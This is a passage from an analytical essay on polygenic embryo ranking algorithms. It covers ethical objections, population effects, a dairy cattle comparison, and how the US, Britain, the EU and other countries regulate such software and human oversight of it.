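Michael Sandel, in *The Case against Perfection* (2007), objects to the desire for mastery behind the parents' choice. He thinks parents should accept children as gifts, and that the urge to design them damages this acceptance even if the child isn't harmed. Parents who take whatever embryo ranks first show less of this urge than a couple who weight every trait in a spreadsheet. Sandel's objection therefore conflicts with the usual remedy for abdication, which is an individualized algorithm, because making the choice more the parents' own also makes the child more a product of their wishes.

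Suter sees the same danger. She expects companies to promote individualized algorithms as a way to find an ideal child, and expects parents to be more disappointed if the child turns out differently. Ishii warns of false expectations and of treating children as objects, and points out that a child's environment and own decisions may make the prediction wrong. Parents could lessen this conflict by choosing their own weights for serious diseases and leaving out other traits, since they can hope a child avoids schizophrenia without planning who the child will be.

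In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), Jürgen Habermas worried that a person who grows up knowing that someone else chose her genes might not feel that she was the sole author of her life. He also thought her relationship with her parents would be unequal in a new way, because she could never revise their decision. If her parents delegated the choice to software, neither they nor the company could tell her why she was chosen. Her parents might say that the software ranked her first, and the company would reply that her parents made the choice.

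Habermas's objection is more serious for editing than for selection, because nobody edited the genes of a selected embryo and ranking usually has a small effect. Still, people can be hurt by the reasons for a choice even when it made little difference. Parents who can tell their child "we wanted to spare you your grandfather's illness" give a better explanation than parents who can only cite a score.

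Another standard is the child's right to an open future, which Joel Feinberg described in 1980. He argued that parents should not close off options that a child should be free to take up as an adult. Lowering the risk of disease usually keeps options open. Choosing an embryo for a particular talent doesn't directly remove any, but parents who have paid for musical ability may press a child to use it. The standard is therefore a better guide to how parents should treat the child than to which embryo they should choose.

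### Disability and the conditions of choice

An index strengthens the disability-rights objection to selection, because someone must assign a number to how bad each condition is. People without a disability often misjudge this. In 1999 Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger reported that just over half of the people with serious disabilities they interviewed rated their quality of life as good or excellent, which outsiders rarely expect. Parents who set their own weights may make the same mistake, so an informed choice requires knowing something about life with a condition as well as its probability. *Prenatal genomics and autism* reports that even people directly affected by autism disagree widely about genetic testing, and concludes that clinics should offer information neutrally instead of assuming what people want.

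The reproductive-justice movement, which Black women activists in the United States founded in 1994, criticises the emphasis on individual choice. It defends the right to have children, the right not to, and the right to raise them in safe and decent conditions. From this point of view, a couple's freedom to reject a ranking depends on the support they would have if the child became ill. Parents with good health insurance and schools that support disabled children can risk choosing the embryo ranked third, while parents without them may follow the index, however well they understand it, because they can't take that risk.

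Other people's choices can change the conditions under which parents choose. The Nation's *A Challenge to Progressives on Choice* warns that if embryo testing makes a disorder rare, companies may lose interest in treating it and services for children who have it may suffer. The article concludes that society must decide collectively which disorders clinics may screen for. That would limit parents' choices, but it might also protect those who want to refuse testing. A better consent process could not protect them, because the pressure on them comes from outside the clinic.

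### Free from the state, dependent on the vendor

*The principle of genomic liberty*, an essay about future law on genetic selection and editing, proposes that parents have a right to choose their children's genomes freely. The right protects parents mainly against the state. Exceptions include choices that are clearly very unsafe or would do extreme harm to other people. Some choices get extra protection, and the choice not to intervene at all gets some of the strongest. The author admits to knowing almost nothing about law and presents the proposal as a starting point for discussion.

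The proposal would protect parents well against a government that wanted to impose an index. The author accepts Savulescu's principle as a moral principle but opposes making it a legal duty, because well-being is hard to define and people have different ideas of a good life for their children. The same reasoning counts against a generic index that everyone uses by habit, but the proposal offers little protection against that. It defends parents only weakly against social pressure and professional ethics, and a company could keep the weights in its index secret without violating the proposal.

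It also relies on feedback from the children, who will grow up and say whether their parents chose well, so that society can learn from them. This is why the author would let the state ban choices that leave a child permanently unable to communicate. Relying on feedback makes sense for editing that causes a noticeable trait. With polygenic selection, people cannot know whether a slightly lower risk of diabetes made a difference to them, or which weight in the index led to their birth, so society could not learn from their testimony that a company had weighted diseases badly.

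The extra protection for choices aimed at a child's well-being applies when those choices are "well-informed". Parents who followed a secret index would struggle to meet that standard, though the general right would still cover them. Keeping that general protection is probably the correct legal result, because a state that could cancel reproductive decisions for lack of understanding would be more dangerous than a bad index. But it leaves the parents dependent on the vendor. Suppose they return for a second child after five years, and the company has replaced its index and won't release the old weights. Although no government has restricted them, they can't find out why their first child's embryo ranked first or whether the new ranking reflects the same priorities.

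## What happens when many families follow the same algorithm

A couple could understand an embryo ranking, agree with its weights, and still contribute to a collective result they would have opposed. In South Korea, parents who wanted sons pushed the ratio at birth to about 116 boys for every 100 girls in 1990, though probably few of them wanted a generation with too few women. Attitudes then changed, and by the late 2000s the ratio had fallen back to about 106. Embryo rankings could have a similar collective effect if thousands of couples used them to avoid the same risks or favour the same traits.

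### A loop in five steps

With a shared algorithm, the effect might feed on itself. The evidence for the steps is very uneven.

1. Families use scores built from the same data and weights. This is partly present practice. Both composite indexes on sale are generic, and developers estimate the effects of variants from a limited number of large studies. Nobody appears to have published a measure of how much the companies' data overlap.
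2. The families make similar selections. Each couple has different embryos, so what they share is a direction, such as away from schizophrenia. In the simulation described earlier, scoring methods agreed on the top embryo more often than chance but less than half the time.
3. Fewer people have the disfavoured traits. There is good evidence of this for conditions that a test can identify almost with certainty. In 2021 Gert de Graaf, Frank Buckley and Brian Skotko estimated that terminations after prenatal testing had cut the number of babies born with Down's syndrome in Europe by 54% in 2011 to 2015. For polygenic traits the effect is only a calculation so far.
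4. Norms change. People who no longer know anyone with a condition might judge it more harshly, or blame parents who didn't select against it. No study appears to have traced such a change to embryo selection.
5. New data and weights reflect the new norms. This is speculation. Suter imagined clinics basing their formulas for non-medical traits on surveys of community preferences, which would pick up harsher attitudes directly. An index based on years of life lost could drift too. If companies stopped developing treatments for a disease that had become rare, patients would die younger and the index would count the disease as worse. Better treatment would have the opposite effect, so the loop could also run down.

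Norms can also change before any trait becomes rarer. The consumer genetics company 23andMe once patented a tool that predicts a child's traits from the parents' DNA. After critics accused it of promoting designer babies, it decided against using the tool to choose sperm or egg donors. Suter, who describes the case, expected the public to gradually become more tolerant, and Nucleus has since advertised genetic prediction on the New York subway. Two companies are weak evidence of a trend, but if attitudes have softened, advertising and familiarity are likelier causes than the loop, because far too few children have been selected to make any trait less common.

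### How far the average could move

The shift in a population's average over one generation equals the share of births that involve selection times the average gain per selected child. According to the HFEA's *Fertility treatment 2024* (2026), IVF accounted for 3.2% of British births in 2024, or about 21,400 babies, on preliminary figures. The share from assisted reproduction in Japan was higher, at 11.7% in 2023. *Assisted Reproductive Technology in Japan* reports 85,048 such newborns that year, and *Insured Fertility Care in Japan* reports 727,288 births in all.

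The table uses the earlier gains of 0.26 standard deviations from choosing among five embryos and 0.72 from choosing among 1,000, with an R² of 0.10.

| Scenario | Shift in the average, in standard deviations | Same shift in height | A disease with a 30% lifetime risk falls to |
|---|---|---|---|
| All British IVF births, five embryos each | 0.008 | 0.6 mm | 29.7% |
| All Japanese assisted births, five embryos each | 0.03 | 2 mm | 29% |
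| Half of all births, 1,000 embryos each | 0.36 | 27 mm | 20% |

The first two rows are well above current levels. Britain bans polygenic screening, most IVF patients elsewhere don't use it, and many don't have five viable embryos. In the United States, where the screening is legal, ASRM's *For the First Time, More Than 100,000 Babies Born Through IVF* (2026) reports 100,158 IVF babies in 2024, a share of births similar to Britain's. The third row is speculation, since it requires IVG to work cheaply and half of all parents to want it.

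Asia News Network's *More than 1 in 7 newborns in South Korea* (2026) puts the share of births after infertility treatment at 15.1% in 2024, up from 8.7% in 2019. That figure includes artificial insemination, which gives a couple no embryos to rank, so it doesn't show that South Korea is further along in embryo selection.

Every row also assumes that all the families select for the same single trait. If an index gave equal weight to 20 unrelated traits, the gain in each would shrink by a factor of about 4.5, the square root of 20, so the 27 millimetres would become 6. Changes in living conditions can raise average height far more than that. In 2016 the NCD Risk Factor Collaboration, an international network of health researchers, estimated that South Korean women born in 1996 were about 20 centimetres taller than those born a century earlier.

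### Does everyone become more alike?

Suter worries that people born through selection would be less diverse if many parents relied on generic algorithms. She thinks individualized algorithms would reduce diversity less if parents' preferences varied enough, though social pressure could make those preferences more alike. She also grants that some loss of diversity would be welcome if it meant fewer children had severe diseases.

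The main reply is that scores capture only a small part of human variation. A score with an R² of 0.10 leaves nine tenths of the variation in a trait unexplained, and about half of the variation it does explain is between families, which embryo selection can't reduce. Even if every couple in a country picked the best of 1,000 embryos for height, the spread of heights in the next generation would shrink by only about 2%.

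If only half the couples selected, the spread would grow by about 5%, because the population would consist of two groups with different averages. The risks of sameness and inequality therefore arise under largely opposite conditions, since a population becomes more uniform only when nearly everyone selects, while partial use increases the differences between people.

The frequencies of individual variants would also change slowly. Suppose 1,000 equally important variants account for the whole height score, and each has two equally common versions. If every couple chose the best of 1,000 embryos, the version of each that increases height would rise from 50% to about 52.6% in one generation. After ten generations, or nearly three centuries, it would reach roughly 75%, so both versions would still be common.

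The reply is weaker for rare variants, which can disappear by chance, and for single variants with large effects, which software can remove much faster. It also doesn't cover unusual people whom the studies barely describe. In *Downside risks of genomic selection*, the blogger tsvibt gives the example of a valuable quirk that depends on several variants occurring together. An ordinary association study would miss the combination, and if each variant had a slightly bad score on its own, selection would break the combination up. The essay lists possible harms without estimating how likely they are. tsvibt suspects that some of the risks to the gene pool would arise only if most people used strong selection for generations, but has not checked the mathematics.

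### When every family has the same error

Suppose 100,000 families use polygenic rankings, and each score has a 10% chance of having a serious hidden flaw. If ten independent scores serve 10,000 families each, an average of one will be flawed, affecting 10,000 families. If everyone uses a single score, there is a 10% chance that a flaw affects all 100,000, so the average is again 10,000.

With ten scores, it is more likely that some families will be harmed, since the chance that at least one score is flawed is 65%. But the chance that all ten are flawed is one in ten billion. Researchers could also compare children selected using one company's score to those selected using the other nine. If there were only one score, they would have to compare those children to children whose parents had not used it, and those parents might differ in age, wealth or fertility. If everyone used that score,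 researchers could only compare the children to earlier generations.

Using a single score would let scientists concentrate on checking it. If the extra scrutiny lowered the chance of a flaw from 10% to 4%, the expected number of affected families would fall from 10,000 to 4,000. That would make a single score worthwhile if people could correct a flaw quickly, but a flaw involving diseases of middle age could take fifty years to appear.

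Scores from different companies aren't necessarily independent. As tsvibt points out, most studies measure people who were born alive and survived to take part. A variant that kills embryos or infants would rarely appear in the data, and every score built from such data could fail to account for it. Two companies might rank a couple's embryos differently because of random errors and still both miss the same lethal variant.

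A choice that looks harmless can also worsen another trait, because one variant can affect several traits, which geneticists call pleiotropy. The sickle-cell variant of the HBB gene, which carries instructions for part of haemoglobin, is a well-documented example. People with two copies have a serious blood disease, while people with one copy are usually healthy and have some protection against malaria. In a study from a country without malaria, the variant might look slightly harmful or useless.

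The effect on the population depends on the selection rule. When both parents have one copy, about a quarter of their embryos have two, half have one and a quarter have none. A clinic that screens only for sickle-cell disease would reject the embryos with two copies, and about two thirds of the rest would still carry the variant. A score that deducted points for every copy would favour embryos with none. In a region with malaria, widespread use of that score would gradually remove the population's protection, even though every family had avoided a real disease.

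This use of a known biological effect is hypothetical. Widen and colleagues found no significant trade-off among the 20 diseases in their index, but that finding provides little evidence about traits that nobody measured.

### What happened to dairy cattle

Dairy breeders already use DNA-based indexes to decide which animals reproduce. The main American index, Lifetime Net Merit, combines predictions for economically important traits to estimate, in dollars, how much profit an animal will pass on to its offspring. The index draws on a database with more than nine million sets of genetic data, according to *The role of a national evaluation system in promoting dairy sustainability*.

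Breeders once waited for a bull's daughters to give milk before they judged him. The first official predictions from DNA came out in January 2009, and *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle* reports that within a few years, most breedings used bulls evaluated only by DNA. The average gain in net merit rose from $40 a year in the five years before 2010 to $85 a year afterwards, partly because breeders used younger bulls. According to *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection*, the average age of bulls when their offspring were born fell from six years to three.

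The gains were real, but fertility had declined in an earlier period when breeders concentrated on milk yield. Between 1964 and 2004, the annual milk yield of American Holsteins rose by 79%, from 6,309 to 11,324 kilograms, while cows came to need about 30 days longer to conceive. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* describes a University of Minnesota herd that researchers had bred without selection since 1964 and kept under the same conditions as selected cows. The herd's milk yield and fertility did not change, which suggests that selection, rather than feed or housing, caused the fertility decline in other Holsteins.

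García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals*, found that breeders responded by selecting considerably more strongly for fertility and longevity after DNA-based prediction arrived. A better index can therefore repair damage from a worse one, as long as the variation needed to improve the neglected trait still exists and someone measures that trait.

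Genetic variation has shrunk in Holstein cattle. In North America, inbreeding, measured as the share of the genome in long stretches where an animal's two copies match, rose from 12% in 2011 to 15% in 2016. A breed's effective population size is the number of randomly mating animals that would lose variation at the same rate. *Genomic diversity and population structure analysis of four geographically distinct Holstein cattle* cites effective sizes of 49 to 127 in several countries, despite the breed's enormous numbers, and attributes the low diversity partly to overuse of a few top bulls. *Linkage- and ROH-based genomic relationship matrices for IBD based management* warns that such losses can make a population less able to adapt to future breeding goals.

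Faster selection doesn't always lead to a significant rise in inbreeding. In France, Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues (2019) found in *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* that annual genetic gains rose by 50% in Montbéliarde bulls, 71% in Normande and 33% in Holstein. *Genomic Analysis, Progress and Future Perspectives in Dairy Cattle Selection* reports that inbreeding grew significantly in Holsteins but not in the other two breeds. Evidently, the way breeders used the predictions mattered, as well as the predictions' accuracy.

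The clearest difference between cattle breeding and embryo selection in people is the risk of inbreeding. A popular bull can father thousands of calves while most males father none. With embryo selection, each couple still has their own child, who inherits half of each parent's DNA, so a few people don't become the ancestors of everyone else. Farmers also agree that they want profitable cows, whereas parents have no such common aim. And farmers can see the results within a few years, since a generation takes three years in cattle, compared with nearly thirty in people.

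Sperm donation is a closer parallel, because one donor can have children with many women. Treatments using donated eggs, sperm or embryos led to about one in 137 British births in 2024, according to the HFEA. Some sperm banks already offer matching software. Suter describes GenePeeks, a company that simulated thousands of possible children for each pairing of a woman and a donor, then filtered out donors with a high risk of passing on a recessive disease. It had suspended the service by 2018. Such matching depends on the woman's genes, so different customers would get different lists, whereas a polygenic index of donors, a plausible extension, would put the same few men at the top of every list. Britain limits each donor to ten families, so the concentration there would stay far below that in Holstein cattle.

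### Stigma, routine and unequal access

A shared ranking can harm people even if it causes no measurable genetic change. Suter argues that if algorithms routinely screen out particular groups, they could stigmatise members of those groups and encourage discrimination. Cultural pressure now pushes people towards certain reproductive choices, but they still decide for themselves. A widely used generic algorithm would make the same judgement each time. These are arguments, and no study appears to have measured stigma from polygenic embryo selection.

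Martschenko and Trejo (2026), in *Emerging embryo-selection technologies are currently 'little more than snake oil,'* add that teachers or relatives who believe selected children are better may treat them differently, even when the scores made no real difference. This could also hurt the selected children. A girl whose parents paid to select her for a high intelligence score may get more encouragement than her cousin, but less sympathy when she fails an exam.

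Access to IVF is already unequal. Martschenko and Trejo note that Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes, doesn't cover it. In Britain, the share of IVF cycles that were publicly funded fell from 35% in 2019 to 28% in 2024, according to the HFEA, and ranged from 25% in England to 54% in Scotland.

Among British patients aged 18 to 37, about 30% of embryos transferred to Black and Asian patients led to a birth, compared with 36% for white patients. The HFEA's data don't explain the gap. Failed transfers reduce the gain from ranking embryos, so patients with lower birth rates would benefit less. Many Black and Asian patients would also have less accurate scores.

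Martschenko and Trejo give the example of Pacific Islander Americans, who have higher rates of diabetes and heart disease than white Americans for reasons that include poverty and poor access to healthy food. If embryo selection worked mainly for white families, it could add a genetic difference to a gap that social conditions created. They fear such differences could accumulate over generations.

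Whether the gains from selection accumulate depends on whom people have children with. If a family line gains 0.26 standard deviations from selection in every generation, but its members always marry people from families that don't select, its advantage levels off at 0.52, because each child inherits only half of what the line has accumulated. If its members marry only people from lines that also select, the advantage keeps growing, to about 2.6 after ten generations, or roughly three centuries. People often marry within their own social class, but seldom so strictly for that long, so the real figure would lie somewhere between 0.52 and 2.6.

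Strong selection could widen the gap much sooner. If half of families chose the best of 1,000 embryos for a trait, about four fifths of the people more than two standard deviations above today's average would come from that half. Everyone else would notice the difference where school places or well-paid jobs depend on the trait. Suter expects rich families to benefit twice, since they could select for advantages and also avoid serious illnesses, whose costs they could more easily afford.

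Some benefits don't come at someone else's expense. Martschenko and Trejo give the example of relief from chronic pain, which Trejo and his mother have both suffered from. Unequal access to screening would still be unfair, but the obvious remedy would be to offer accurate screening to more people.

### Dependence that later generations could not reverse

People born through present-day embryo selection can have children through sex like anyone else. If the companies that offer it closed tomorrow, future parents would lose only a modest expected gain.

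Some families already pass on a dependence on fertility treatment, for reasons unrelated to rankings. Some men make very little sperm because part of their Y chromosome is missing. Clinics can help them have children by injecting a single sperm into an egg, but their sons inherit the same Y chromosome and will probably need treatment too. The treatment is usually still well worth it for these families, because without it they would have no genetic child.

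In the strongest version of the scenario, which tsvibt calls "restricted mating", whole populations born through some future methods might run such a high risk of having sick children naturally that they would have to use selection themselves. Most polygenic scores assume that a second copy of a variant does as much good as the first. If a variant makes up 1% of the copies of a gene in a population, only about one person in 10,000 has two, so a study could easily miss that two copies cause a disease. If selection or editing raised the variant's share to 30%, about 9% of people would have two.

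Software could hide the problem by picking embryos with one copy. If everyone had a single copy of each of ten such variants, about 94% of naturally conceived children would have two copies of at least one and would be ill. Only one embryo in 1,024 would have exactly one copy of all ten, so parents would need many embryos and software to choose among them. Nothing like this exists, and a regulator that foresaw it would have generations to act. The dependence would become irreversible only if all of the following were true.

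1. Most births involve selection or editing for many generations. Even Japan's 11.7% covers all assisted reproduction, whether or not anyone ranked the embryos by DNA.
2. The methods are far more powerful than today's, with thousands of embryos per couple or many edits per embryo.
3. Nearly all families push the same variants in the same direction, because they use similar weights and those weights hardly change.
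4. The harm stays hidden until the variants are common, perhaps because it appears late in life, needs two copies or depends on a new infection.
5. The lost alternatives are gone everywhere. No large group has kept conceiving through sex, and nobody can restore the old variants from stored cells or DNA records.
6. Natural conception has become too dangerous for most people to return to.

The fifth condition is especially hard to meet. A group of 100 unrelated people has a better than 99.99% chance of carrying at least one copy of any given variant with a population frequency of 5%, so a small religious community that refused selection would preserve most common variation. But restoring a variant to its old frequency could take many generations without editing, and editing would mean relying on the same kind of technology.

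Social dependence would require much less. If services for children with a rare condition closed, a couple might feel unable to refuse selection even though natural conception was no riskier than before. Later generations could reverse this dependence by funding the services again, if enough voters still thought they were needed.

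## Which rules and safeguards would keep people in charge

Most of the law on embryo selection concerns which traits people may select for, and very little covers who or what does the selecting. A country can ban tests for eye colour and still let clinics transfer whichever embryo a program ranks as having the lowest risk of heart disease. Another could allow every test but require parents to decide how much each result counts in the ranking. Rules about traits therefore do little to prevent people from approving choices they neither made nor understood.

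### The United States

No federal law deals specifically with choosing embryos. The FDA treats image-based and polygenic rankings very differently. It classifies software that assesses embryo images as a moderate-risk medical device, so Alife needed clearance for Embryo Predict. The regulation requires clinical testing and describes such software as an aid to choosing among embryos already suitable for transfer.

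Polygenic scores come from laboratory-developed tests, which are designed and run by a single laboratory. The FDA long claimed authority over these tests but seldom used it. In 2024 it issued a rule that would have phased in full review over four years. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down in March 2025, and the FDA withdrew it that September. Polygenic scores therefore don't need the FDA's permission, although image-based software does. Laboratories can still hold federal certification, but it covers how well they run a test, not whether a score predicts disease.

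The FDA could also argue that telling customers about an embryo's health risks is a medical device use that needs clearance. It made this argument about 23andMe's health reports in 2013, when it ordered the company to stop marketing them, according to Medtech Insight's *FDA Comes Down Hard On 23andMe, Putting Consumer-Directed Genetic Testing On Notice*. The agency doesn't appear to have applied this argument to embryo reports, and it would be harder to apply to predictions of IQ, which aren't about disease.

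The remaining safeguard is advertising law. The National Advertising Division's decision against Nucleus is only a recommendation, and Freedom Bunker could find no ruling on the company's appeal by early November 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), however, can go to court. In a case about ancestry and health tests, the FTC alleged that CRI Genetics had advertised a "patented DNA algorithm" that was neither patented nor as accurate as the company claimed. The FTC has also warned other firms against careless claims about algorithms and AI, but no similar case about embryo scores has become public.

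Customers can also sue, but they may struggle to win. A federal judge in Colorado dismissed a proposed class action over a clinic chain's marketing of embryo tests because none of the patients claimed that their own test was inaccurate or had caused a miscarriage or failed pregnancy, according to Law360's *Fertility Chain Beats Suit Alleging Bogus Embryo Test Claims*. Another complaint, *Anderson et al v. Genomic Prediction Inc. et al* (2026), makes allegations about the company's marketing of chromosome testing. If courts applied the Colorado reasoning to polygenic scores, almost nobody could sue, because one child's health can't show that a stated risk was wrong. Advertising regulators are better placed to challenge these claims because they can examine the evidence without waiting for anyone to fall ill.

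Professional bodies have been much firmer than the law. ASRM (2025) announced on 8 December that polygenic screening should not be used clinically. Its committees want the screening confined to research overseen by an ethics board, and consider selection for traits such as height or intelligence to be outside reproductive medicine. ACMG, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, found few studies supporting the test. It judged that the risks of harm currently outweigh the benefits, according to AZoLifeSciences' *New ACMG Statement Urges Caution with Polygenic Risk Score Testing* (2024). ESHRE, the European society for reproductive medicine, agreed with European geneticists that clinical use is unproven and unethical.

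None of these statements binds an American clinic. Ishii also notes a tension in ASRM's advice. The society accepts testing embryos for single-gene diseases that begin in adulthood, and a clinic could use the same reasoning to justify polygenic tests for late-onset disease.

### Britain and three contrasts

British law allows an embryo to be tested only if there is a particular risk that it has a genetic, mitochondrial or chromosomal abnormality. Haining and colleagues explain that the regulator, the HFEA, must also be satisfied that a person with that abnormality will have or develop a serious illness or disability. A polygenic score describes only a degree of risk, so it doesn't meet these conditions.

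British clinics can't lawfully offer genetic scores for embryos, but couples have found a way round this. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that patients were asking clinics for their embryos' raw genetic data, to which data-protection law entitles them, and sending it to Herasight in the United States for scoring. If a couple then ask for a particular embryo without giving a reason, the clinic may never learn that they used a ranking.

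The table adds three countries to the comparison. Its last column follows Ishii's reading of each country's rules. Only Britain has explicitly ruled on polygenic screening.

| Country | Who decides which conditions clinics may test for | Polygenic embryo screening |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Clinics and companies | Allowed |
| United Kingdom | The HFEA, condition by condition | Unlawful |
| Germany | An ethics commission, case by case | Probably not permitted |
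| Australia | Mostly clinicians, within national guidelines | Probably not permitted |
| Japan | The professional society and the clinic | Probably not permitted |

Japan and the United States both rely on professional bodies instead of legislation. Japan's professional society limits testing to chromosome problems and serious hereditary disease and takes part in oversight, whereas the American Society for Reproductive Medicine publishes opinions that clinics may ignore. Australian clinics must follow the national guidelines to keep their accreditation, so the guidelines have some force even where no statute backs them.

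Germany records every application in a national registry, including those the commission refuses. A registry like that would help a society see trends across many separate choices. It would be more useful if it also recorded whether parents had followed a ranking.

Heritable editing faces stricter rules. Every year since 2015, Congress has barred the FDA from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with a deliberately edited embryo. British law forbids clinics from transferring embryos with altered nuclear DNA, and EU law prohibits gene-therapy trials that change the germline. China made implanting edited embryos a crime after the He Jiankui case. None of these laws specifies who may draw up a list of edits. Such a rule is unnecessary while a ban holds, but a country that relaxed its ban would have to write one.

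### Rules about who or what selects

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a rule about selection algorithms themselves. It places special duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can qualify as high-risk if its use is on a list that includes hiring and credit scoring, but not embryo selection. It can also qualify if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. Image-based embryo software probably meets this second condition, because EU device law covers products that support conception and requires outside assessment of most software that informs medical decisions.

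Polygenic scores are harder to classify under EU law. The law on diagnostic tests covers predictions of disease, and genetic tests generally need outside assessment. But the AI Act applies only to systems that infer their outputs in a sufficiently complex way, and a polygenic score may be too simple to count because it is a weighted sum of variants. A prediction of IQ has no medical purpose, so it might fall outside the Act's high-risk category even if a neural network produced it. National embryo laws would still usually stop clinics from using it.

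These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 delayed them until December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Those products would include embryo software. The European Commission has separately proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the duties would no longer apply to them directly.

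Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires manufacturers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or stop it. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

All of this concerns the clinic's staff. For the high-risk uses it lists, which include hiring but not IVF, the Act requires organisations to tell people that a system helped make a decision about them, and it gives those people a right to an explanation. The EU's data-protection regulation adds a general right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. That might stop a clinic from transferring embryos with no human review, unless the patient had explicitly agreed.

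American law has even fewer safeguards. The FDA describes image software as an aid, which implies that a person makes the final choice, but it doesn't specify how. Federal officials are considering rules for generative AI devices that could perform a doctor's duties, and Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the agency's authority over these devices. No country appears to require that parents see or set the weights in a polygenic index, or do anything more than sign.

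### Why a human signature can fail

Legislators like to require human approval because it keeps a person formally responsible and costs little. The evidence that it works is poor. In a 2022 paper, the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. The policies can also make a flawed algorithm look safe and shift the blame from its makers and buyers to the employee who approves its output.

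In an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2025, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

People who must approve an algorithm's decisions can also start doing so without thinking. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had used a program to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. If the figure is roughly right, the doctors signed almost all of these rejections without judging the claims themselves.

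People can be better at rejecting an algorithm's errors when they have evidence of their own. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. The staff didn't know about the fault, but they followed the wrong scores less often than the correct ones. They could also see the caller's allegations and the family's records.

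An embryologist who reviews an image-based ranking can compare it with what she sees in the embryo. A doctor who signs off a polygenic ranking has no separate evidence to set against the score, because an embryo with a high risk of Alzheimer's disease looks like any other. The doctor might catch a mislabelled sample, but not a bad prediction. The parents have their own view of how much each disease matters, which the software lacks. If the law requires a person to check the weight given to each disease, that person should be a parent.

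### What each safeguard would prevent

Telling patients that a clinic used AI lets them refuse it but does little else. The couple whose embryo scored 81 knew that software had produced the number. Haining and colleagues suggest that providers might also have to disclose their commercial interests, but an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore reported in 2005 suggests this could backfire. People guessed the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who earned more when the guesses were too high. When the advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people guessing didn't correct for it enough.

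Publishing the weights addresses a different failure, in which parents adopt a company's values without knowing it. Few parents will read a formula, but counsellors, journalists and rival companies will, much as Herasight scrutinized and challenged its competitors' accuracy claims, and this can help parents indirectly. A report could also include one plain sentence for parents: "Embryo 2 would come first if you gave dementia twice the weight this index does."

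Making a model interpretable doesn't always help people notice its mistakes. In experiments that Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Daniel Goldstein and colleagues published in 2021, people estimated the prices of flats with help from a model. Those who saw a simple, transparent model could predict its output better but were worse at spotting its large errors, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Interpretability is probably more useful to a laboratory that has time to audit the software than to an embryologist with a patient waiting.

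Asking parents for their priorities before they see any scores keeps them from adjusting those priorities to suit the top-ranked embryo, but the wording of the question matters a great deal. Suppose a couple rates the importance of type 1 diabetes and heart disease at eight out of ten each, and their embryos differ by 0.1 percentage points in the risk of type 1 diabetes and by 6 points in the risk of heart disease. Software that rescaled both differences to the same range would treat a difference of 1 child in 1,000 as equal to a difference of 60 in 1,000. It would be better to ask the couple how much extra risk of one disease they would accept to lower the risk of the other by one percentage point.

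Independent counselling is the best remedy for misread percentages, such as the 35% reduction for type 1 diabetes. ASRM's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for monogenic adult-onset conditions* (2024) strongly recommends a counsellor experienced in both the testing and IVF, even for single-gene diseases that begin in adulthood, which are much easier to explain. Nucleus makes counselling optional, according to Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* reports that the company says it can screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases as well as traits. No counsellor could discuss every result. Haining and colleagues raise the possibility of an impartial information service with no ties to clinics that sell the test. A levy on each test sold seems the obvious way to pay for it.

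Limits on traits are meant to prevent competition for advantage and the stigma of ranking people. They usually don't address who does the selecting. One exception is a proposal that Haining and colleagues attribute to Chin and colleagues, which would allow scores only for diseases that doctors have diagnosed in the embryo's parents or grandparents. A couple with five embryos and a family history of diabetes and Alzheimer's disease would then receive ten risk figures instead of 100, and could compare the embryos without an index. But any list of permitted conditions also contains value judgements, which officials would make.

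A clinic can tell whether staff have stopped checking the algorithm's rankings if it logs their overrides and also records each embryologist's choice before she sees the scores. The AI Act will require users of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but a pregnancy lasts longer than that, so a clinic that deleted its logs at six months couldn't compare the overrides with the births. Regulators shouldn't set a target for overrides, because staff could meet it by rejecting good rankings at random.

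Independent validation would catch scores that don't work. Martschenko and Trejo (2026), in *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*, call the field dangerously underregulated, and the lack of independent validation would be the cheapest gap to close. A public laboratory could hold DNA from pairs of siblings of whom only one has a disease, send it to each company without saying which sibling is ill, and publish the results. It would need about 200 pairs to distinguish a score that picks the right sibling 60% of the time from a coin toss, and about 1,200 to distinguish 60% from 64%. A score that performs no better than chance, as Herasight found for Nucleus's old ADHD score, would probably fail the test with 200 pairs. But validation checks only the predictions, so an index that combines several of them can pass even if it weights them in a way most parents would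 reject.

Following the children is the only way to find out what selection did to them, but it is slow and protects only later families, not the couples who take part. If choosing among five embryos lowers the risk of type 2 diabetes from 30% to 21%, researchers would need about 370 selected people and 370 others to detect the difference reliably. They would also have to wait fifty years or more. The wait would be shorter for type 1 diabetes, which often appears in childhood, but detecting a reduction of 0.12 percentage points would take about 30,000 people in each group, and no company has anywhere near that many customers.

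Ishii argues that if a country permits polygenic selection, parents who use it should tell their children. The children should then be able to decide whether to learn their own scores, and have genetic counselling if they do.

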